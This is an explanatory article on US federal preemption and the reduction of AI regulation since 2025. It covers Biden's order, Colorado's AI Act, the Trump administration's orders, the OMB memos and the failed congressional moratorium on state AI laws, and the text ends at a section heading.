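# Federal Preemption and the Reduction of AI Regulation in the United States since 2025

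## American AI rules in January 2025, and how federal law can displace state law

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Since January 2025 it has been at the center of a dispute over who gets to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. During 2025 the second Trump administration withdrew much of the federal government's own AI oversight. The states kept legislating. All of them considered AI bills that year, and 38 adopted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The White House and its allies in Congress also targeted state laws with a proposed ban on enforcing them, an executive order, lawsuits and a series of bills. Supporters of preemption argue that a "patchwork" of differing state rules slows American companies, especially start-ups. Opponents reply that the federal government wants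 to remove the states' rules without writing any of its own. In 2026, however, the federal government itself began to restrain the most advanced AI models.

Congress had never passed a general AI statute, so the new administration had none to repeal. It had passed narrower laws. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish lists of the AI systems they use. Neither regulates how private companies build or sell AI. Existing laws still applied to AI, including the ban on discrimination in lending, which covered lenders that used algorithms. But the main federal rules for the companies building the most capable models came from one presidential document.

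### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. This one, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and consists mostly of tasks for agencies, with deadlines for guidelines, risk assessments, pilot projects and hiring plans. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

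The big exception was that Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or had shown an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performs well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

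Nobody can measure abilities like these before a model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department wrote better technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data center, had fast enough links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

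A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans and the security around them, who held the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, and on whether the model could copy itself. The reporting provision did not require companies to get permission, and it gave the government no power to block a release.

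Biden's order could direct federal agencies, but it could bind anyone else only through a statute, so even this modest duty needed one. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies for that purpose. For a companion measure, which would require US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

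Biden assigned the testing guidance to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of dual-use models. The department gave much of this work to the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST. No act of Congress created the institute, and it could not compel a company to hand over a model.

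Biden also set rules for the government's own use of AI, relying on the president's own authority to manage the executive branch. His order required the White House budget office to write guidance under which each agency would appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its AI systems affected people's rights or safety. Those practices included checking data quality, testing for discrimination, telling people when AI was used, monitoring systems after launch, and giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision went against them. The order discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI. It left out national security systems, which were to get separate treatment, and it encouraged independent regulators to act but did not bind them.

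President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CounselStack. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one.

### Colorado's AI Act

Unlike Congress, Colorado had by then passed a law putting broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. It was the first state to do so, according to the National Law Review. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, Senate Bill 24-205, on May 17, 2024, after final votes of 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, as listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a letter to legislators, Polis said he had signed with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect.

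Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) regulates AI systems based on the decisions they help to make, whereas Biden's reporting duty was based on the size of a model. Under the enacted text, a system is "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision with a significant effect on a person's access to education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Spreadsheets and spell-checkers are exempt unless they are a substantial factor in such a decision.

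The act targets algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" on the basis of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing discrimination law. The word "impact" extends it to a system that applies one formula to everybody but produces worse results for one group, whether or not anyone intended that. The definition excludes a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of AI solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

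Both the developer (the company that builds a system) and the deployer (the business or body that uses it on people) must use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that uses reasonable care does not break the law merely because its system produces a bad result. If a company meets the act's specific requirements, there is a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, so the state must prove that it did not.

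The law requires considerable paperwork. If a property company with 200 employees buys a tenant-screening tool, the tool's developer has to give it documentation covering the tool's purpose, the types of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the developer evaluated it for discrimination, and what the developer did to reduce that risk. The property company, as deployer, has to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. It has to tell applicants that it is using the tool before it makes a decision about them. If it rejects an applicant, it has to give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If either company discovers that the tool has discriminated, it must inform the state's attorney general within 90 days.

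A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees can skip the risk program and the impact assessment if it does not train the system on its own data and meets a few other conditions, but it must still use reasonable care and notify people. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected tenant cannot sue under it. A company has a defense if it finds and fixes its own violation while following a recognized risk framework. The act also exempts systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration has approved, and it treats a bank as compliant if the bank's regulators already impose equally strict AI rules.

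The act did not take effect on February 1, 2026, as scheduled. Lawmakers tried to agree on substantive changes during the 2025 regular session and a special session in August but failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. They instead postponed the start date to June 30, 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, fiscal note for *SB 25B-004*, 2025), and Polis signed the postponement on August 28. Colorado adopted a replacement law in 2026.

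### Three kinds of preemption

Congress could override a state law like Colorado's. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on ports and waterways displaced several of Washington State's safety rules for oil tankers.

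How far a federal law displaces state law depends on what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), describes Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone" of the Supreme Court's analysis. The Court has sometimes added a presumption against preemption, under which federal law displaces state law in areas that states have traditionally governed, such as public health and safety, only if that was Congress's clear purpose. This presumption can help states defend their laws, but the Court has applied it inconsistently. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply to statutes with an explicit preemption clause, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether it does.

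Such a clause produces **express preemption**. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that this clause blocks state lawsuits over the missing cancer warning on the weedkiller Roundup (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without a warning. In the law firm Dechert's reading, the Court treated that approval as a binding federal requirement and signaled that its reasoning extends to other products covered by similar clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

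**Field preemption** can apply even when a statute has no preemption clause. It arises when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety is the standard example. A state cannot write its own radiation-safety code for a reactor, even one that agrees with the federal code.

**Conflict preemption** applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when it could obey both but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress wanted. The Court found the first kind of conflict in 2011, when it threw out state claims that generic drug manufacturers should have used a stronger warning, because federal law makes a generic drug carry the same label as the brand-name original. It found the second kind in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the plaintiff argued that her car should have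 had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and the Court held that her claim would frustrate that plan.

Obstacle preemption is the most flexible form, because it depends heavily on how a judge describes the federal goal. Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected the Court's approach to it as "inconsistent with the Constitution". But even obstacle preemption requires a federal law. In January 2025 there was no federal AI statute that could contain a preemption clause, occupy a field or be obstructed by Colorado's law. Ropes & Gray regards that absence as a serious problem for any claim that state AI laws conflict with federal law.

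### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

When Congress legislates, it also chooses how much state law to displace. **Floor preemption** sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state rules but allows stricter ones. Under the federal statute on electronic payments, for example, a state law is not "inconsistent" with the statute merely because it protects consumers better.

**Ceiling preemption** also displaces stricter state rules. The federal meat inspection statute bars state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" its own, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on that phrase to strike down California rules for slaughterhouses. The slaughterhouses could have complied with both sets of rules, but California's were still preempted because they required more than the federal ones. But Adkins and colleagues point out that the Court has read two statutes with this wording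 to let states keep requirements that match the federal ones, and to let injured people claim damages under those state requirements even where federal law offers none.

For AI companies, whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling matters more than whether it is called "preemption". A federal floor would leave a stricter Colorado act in place, while a ceiling on the same subject would override it.

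A **savings clause** lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force, but it does not always protect them from preemption. In *Geier*, the federal car safety statute provided that meeting federal standards does not "exempt any person from any liability under common law". The justices agreed that this kept the plaintiff's claim clear of the statute's express preemption clause, but they held that conflict preemption defeated the claim anyway. Legislators can also limit how long preemption lasts by adding a sunset clause, which repeals a provision automatically. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) lists sunset clauses among the less common devices.

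### Statutes, agency rules, policy statements and executive orders

Only some federal actions count as law under the Supremacy Clause. A statute does if Congress has the constitutional power to pass it, as it did with the pesticide act.

A federal agency's rule can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency authority to make it. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), by the legal advocacy group Better Balance, cites a 1982 case in which a federal banking regulator had allowed savings and loan associations to demand full repayment of a mortgage when the borrower sold the house. California law restricted the practice, and the federal rule prevailed.

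A **policy statement** is weaker because it is an agency's published view of what the law means and does not itself bind courts or the public. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, issued one in 1983 on how it decides whether a business practice is deceptive. Judges have found the statement useful, but they apply the statute itself and can interpret it differently from the agency.

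Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, that an executive order can announce the executive branch's goals and direct its officials but generally cannot preempt state law. An order can have government lawyers sue a state, tell agencies to look for grant money they might lawfully withhold, or start the process of writing a rule. Each of those steps needs its own legal authority, as the reporting duty Biden imposed needed the Defense Production Act.

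Companies have to obey a state law until a court rules against the state, even if they have a sound preemption claim. Ropes & Gray describes four ways to bring such a claim to court. A company can raise preemption as a defense when a state tries to penalize it. It can also sue the responsible state official beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. One state can sue another if it shows an injury of its own. The federal government can also sue a state directly, as it has sued Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and Missouri over a statute that declared federal gun regulations invalid.

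## The federal government withdraws its own AI oversight rules, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order as item (ggg). In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

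The revocation ended the order but not the actions agencies had already taken under it, as the think tank Brookings noted in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might stand in the way of "America's global AI dominance". The responsible agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime.

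All of this applied only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". This standard phrase matters because an agency usually has to go through a formal process to repeal a regulation it has formally adopted. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memos on the government's use of AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

Trump also gave his reasons in Order 14179, describing the existing policies as barriers to innovation and saying he wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In December 2025, he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is a strong description of an order that mostly asked private companies for reports. The administration had a better case for concern about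 future regulation, since agencies had dozens of projects under way and some would have become binding rules.

### What the developer of a very large model owed, before and after

One of those projects concerned the reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company was partway through a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations when Trump took office.

Until January 20, 2025, companies had to report qualifying AI training runs to the Commerce Department, which had begun collecting this information in early 2024 through surveys under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any qualifying training run under way or planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

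After January 20, the company could finish training the model and release it without reporting anything about it to the federal government. It could still share information voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do in their August 2024 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

One other federal rule used the same threshold. The Biden administration issued export controls in its last week, which would have required a license to send abroad the weights of many unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

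In practice, the government lost information about such runs. The statutes behind the duty remained in force, so a president could restore it with a new order. Biden's AI order had also amended an older order on foreign hackers. The national emergency behind that older order remained in effect too, as Trump had to acknowledge in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House.

### The budget office's new memos

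The rules for the government's own use of AI changed much less. Russell Vought, the new director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced both Biden-era memos on April 3, 2025. He could not simply withdraw them because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required such guidance.

The first pair of memos covers how agencies use AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, set minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) merged these into one category, "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights, safety, or access to things like housing, credit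 and government services. Vought presumed that many uses in policing, immigration, health care, public benefits and federal hiring qualify. Brookings found that he dropped two kinds of use from Young's list, those involving election infrastructure and those that copy a person's likeness without consent.

Most of the safeguards survived, but several of those that dealt with discrimination and with the individual on the receiving end did not.

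| Safeguard | Young, March 2024 | Vought, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Written impact assessment, with a reviewer who did not build the system | Yes; agencies should not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Yes; a named official signs to accept the risk |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Checking for different results across demographic groups | Yes; the agency must stop if it cannot deal with the risk of unlawful discrimination | No separate test; the assessment and monitoring cover civil rights |
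| Outside views | Consultation with affected communities | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No general duty |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |

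Under both memos, for example, a housing agency that uses AI to decide who remains eligible for a benefit has to test the system, assess its effects and let tenants appeal. Young's memo also required the agency to tell tenants when AI had contributed to a refusal, but Vought's dropped that requirement. Tenants who don't know that AI was involved will find it harder to argue that it made a mistake, although other laws may still entitle them to an explanation.

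Vought also exempted pilot programs from the safeguards if they were small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer. Young had exempted only controlled tests and evaluations of products the agency might buy, never use under real-world conditions. Young had given agencies until December 1, 2024, to comply or switch off the system, while Vought gave them 365 days, until April 3, 2026.

Both directors let a chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and both required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. Young had already imposed the publication requirement, although Brookings described it as new in 2025. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a federal employer that screens applicants with AI may therefore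 have to choose between applying the safeguards and requesting a waiver. Neither memo covers national security systems or gives members of the public any right to sue.

The chief AI officers kept their jobs, but the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) recast them as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than officials "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

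The second pair of memos covers buying AI. The federal government spent more than $100 billion on information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024), so its contract terms can influence what companies build. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) kept the earlier emphasis on competition, privacy and avoiding dependence on one supplier, and added a preference for American-made AI. He also told agencies to write contracts that permanently bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent, a term Young had only advised them to consider. Suppliers of high-impact systems must accept contract terms that let the agency apply the surviving safeguards.

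Brookings concluded that the continuity between the old and new memos was "more striking than the change". This is true of the administrative structure, which still consists of AI officers, public inventories, impact assessments and waivers. The conclusion is less convincing on discrimination, because Young had told agencies exactly what to measure and Vought left much of that to them. It also has little bearing on private companies, which the memos affect only through government contracts.

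### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's testing had always been voluntary, so renaming it removed no binding rule.

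CAISI stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick kept much of its earlier work, including its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for dangerous capabilities. He directed it toward "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not mention bias or other social harms. He also told CAISI to examine foreign AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior, and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

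Reactions were fairly mild. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because the secretary promised both to free companies from security standards and to hold them to such standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, welcomed the news. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its spokesman, MacKenzie, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

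By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News.

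### Civil rights guidance and disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, removed its AI guidance from its website in late January 2025. The guidance had explained how existing law applied to hiring software. In a 2023 document, for example, the EEOC had warned employers that they could be liable for a discriminatory tool even if an outside vendor had built it.

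The same document gave a rule of thumb for spotting **disparate impact**, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group. If one group passes a screening tool at less than four-fifths the rate of another, that may be a sign. A tool that passes 60 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women falls below that threshold, because women pass at half the rate of men. An employer can then be liable without having intended to discriminate, unless it can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it can lose if it refused an equally good alternative with less impact.

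Removing the guidance did not change the law it described, but employers lost the agency's explanation of how to comply. Trump went further on April 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. He made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, and so causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent.

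Civil rights groups replied that some discrimination is very hard to prove any other way. This is especially true of discrimination by AI. A hiring model trained on past decisions has no intentions for a plaintiff to uncover, and it can rely on a postcode or an employment gap that correlates with race or sex. Statistics on its results may be the only evidence of discrimination.

The order could not repeal disparate-impact liability in employment, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, but it could take federal investigators off these cases. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact, which left workers to hire their own lawyers.

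In an assignment that got less attention, Trump also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, or whether those laws have constitutional defects. Colorado's AI Act, which bans unlawful "differential treatment or impact", was an obvious candidate for that review. The assignment came eight months before the executive order aimed at state AI laws in general.

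### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, summarizes the plan's approach as a federal push for AI development through deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls. According to Counsel Stack, Trump revoked another Biden order, on AI infrastructure, the same day and replaced it with his own.

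The plan is a list of recommended policies, so it does not bind companies or states. It sets out what the president wants from agencies, and two of its recommendations concern state AI laws.

The first is about AI-related federal funds, which the plan opposes sending to states with "burdensome" AI regulations. It recommends that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary grants, and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also promises not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define "burdensome" or "prudent", so a state official could not tell from the plan whether an AI law would cost the state a grant.

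The second gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, broadcasting and other communications, the task of evaluating whether state AI regulations interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. If they did, the agency might have grounds to preempt them. But Congress has never given the FCC general authority over AI software, even though chatbots, like almost everything else on the internet, may reach their users over networks that the FCC regulates.

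The plan also addressed AI's dangers by calling for research into how AI models work and how to control them, CAISI tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Under the plan, this work would fall mainly to government laboratories and voluntary partnerships. More than 90 labor, consumer and environmental groups objected to the overall approach and issued a rival "People's AI Action Plan", in which they accused the White House of letting technology and oil companies write the rules.

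### The FTC reverses the Rytr order

The plan also affected companies the government had already penalized. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review all its final orders and "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The first order the FTC set aside was against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing assistant.

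The FTC had sued Rytr and four other companies in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply (Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* gives the background). Rytr's tool could write customer reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, a user could type in a few words and get back a review with specifics the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had produced enormous numbers of these reviews. The agency argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and the consent order banned it from offering a review-generating service.

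The FTC set that order aside on December 22, 2025. By then only two of its five seats were filled, by Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Ferguson had voted against bringing the case in 2024. The two commissioners found that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of the FTC Act, and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's consumer protection director, said more broadly that the government should not condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

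This objection has some merit. The complaint relied on the potential for fake reviews to mislead shoppers and did not identify one that had. People can also use a word processor to write fake reviews. The counterargument is that Rytr had a feature made for writing reviews, and that it invented the details that made them persuasive. If the FTC has to wait for proof that shoppers were deceived, it will usually act after the fake reviews have spread.

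The reversal was also narrow. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to break the law or lie about what their AI can do, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. In February 2025, under Ferguson, it had finalized another order from the same 2024 sweep, against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human one. Companies whose tools have both honest and dishonest uses have the most to gain from the Rytr reversal. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls such a tool unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

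### "Woke AI" and the government's contracts

While it was cutting rules, the administration made one new demand of AI developers. Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the day the Action Plan came out. It restricts which large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) federal agencies may buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

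Trump's main example of the problem was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. He singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a "destructive" ideology that distorts AI's answers.

The order requires agencies to include the two principles in their contracts when they buy models. If a supplier breaks them and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. A supplier can show compliance by disclosing documents such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) or its test results. Agencies are to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

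The order covers only what the government buys, so companies remain free to sell whatever they like to everyone else. Trump wrote that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doubted that the effect would be limited to government purchases, since few developers want to maintain separate models for the government and the public. The critics also objected that an official who decides which answers are neutral is making a political judgment, and that the order itself names one ideology to avoid. A developer that corrects a real racial bias in its model might reasonably wonder whether an agency would count the correction as a violation.

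### The laws that still applied

None of these orders exempted AI companies from ordinary law. The FTC Act still bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Federal discrimination statutes cover employers, landlords and lenders that use AI, and a lender that rejects an applicant must still give specific reasons, even if an algorithm made the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in many background and tenant-screening reports. The Food and Drug Administration still regulates medical devices that contain AI. State law on negligence and defective products also applies.

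Private plaintiffs can enforce some of these laws without the federal government. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its screening tools. He alleged that the tools had a disparate impact on older applicants. In May 2025, three weeks after Trump signed his order against disparate-impact enforcement, a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

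However, these laws mostly apply after harm has occurred and someone has discovered it. They generally do not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release or to report the results to the government.

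## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws fails in Congress, May to July 2025

State legislatures had begun to fill some of these gaps. In May 2025, House Republicans tried to stop them by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the year's main budget bill. The House passed the bill by one vote. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

### What the House voted for

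The ban first appeared on May 11, in a section about government computers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) proposed giving the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its aging systems with commercial AI. It also provided that for ten years "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

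Under the House bill, states could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but no state or city official could have enforced them. The bill's express preemption clause worked like a ceiling on state regulation. Unlike the pesticide and meat inspection statutes, the bill contained no federal requirements to replace the state ones.

The ban reached furthest through its definition of an automated decision system, which covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making". A system could meet this definition without containing anything most people would call AI. If an insurer sets premiums using scores from a formula fitted to past claims, for example, a state rule about that formula might have become unenforceable.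 In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this point about a later version with the same definition, giving insurance algorithms, self-driving vehicles and the models behind utility rates as examples. Some conservatives had a similar worry about social media, where software recommends most of what children see. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, warned Fox News readers that the ban could cover state child-safety laws.

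The law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) listed existing AI laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah that the ban would preempt, along with more than 1,000 pending bills.

The exceptions mostly favored laws that help AI companies. A state could still enforce a law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its permits. It could also charge reasonable fees and apply general laws to AI, provided they treated AI the same as other technology with a comparable function. Before the floor vote, Republicans added an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties and limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce", according to the privacy association IAPP. That limit would have exempted few systems, since hardly any commercial software stays within one state.

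The ban would have covered Colorado's AI Act, because the act's paperwork duties do not apply to comparable software without AI. The exception for criminal penalties would not have applied, since the state enforces the act through civil cases.

It was less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked general laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported the moratorium, suggested in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that a state could still use its ordinary law against deceptive business practices. But the House-passed text, reproduced in full in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), joined the conditions for exemption with "and". Read literally, it would have spared a consumer protection law only if the law met every condition, including having the promotion of AI as its main purpose.

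### Why Republicans used a budget bill

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. When the committee adopted its communications provisions by 29 votes to 24 on May 14, Axios (2025) noted that this procedure allowed House Republicans to approve technology policies that would normally be hard to pass without Democrats.

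The procedure also meant that the House did not vote on the moratorium alone. On May 22, members approved the whole package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 to 214. The bill ran to more than 1,000 pages and covered many subjects, including taxes and immigration. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the AI provision and would have voted no if she had.

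In return for the lower threshold, reconciliation bills must satisfy the **Byrd rule**, section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act, which bars "extraneous" provisions. These include provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue and those whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to a policy goal. Any senator can object to a provision. The presiding officer then decides whether it breaks the rule, with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

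A ban on enforcing state laws does not spend or raise any money, so supporters needed to connect it to something that did. They argued that state regulation might interfere with the Commerce Department's $500 million computer upgrade, according to *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState. This was not very plausible, because a Colorado rule about tenant screening has no bearing on whether a federal department can install new software. Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that the claim "strains credulity". Even Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said the ban sounded like a policy change and was "unlikely to make it", according to an Associated Press story that MarketBeat carried.

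### Broadband money as leverage

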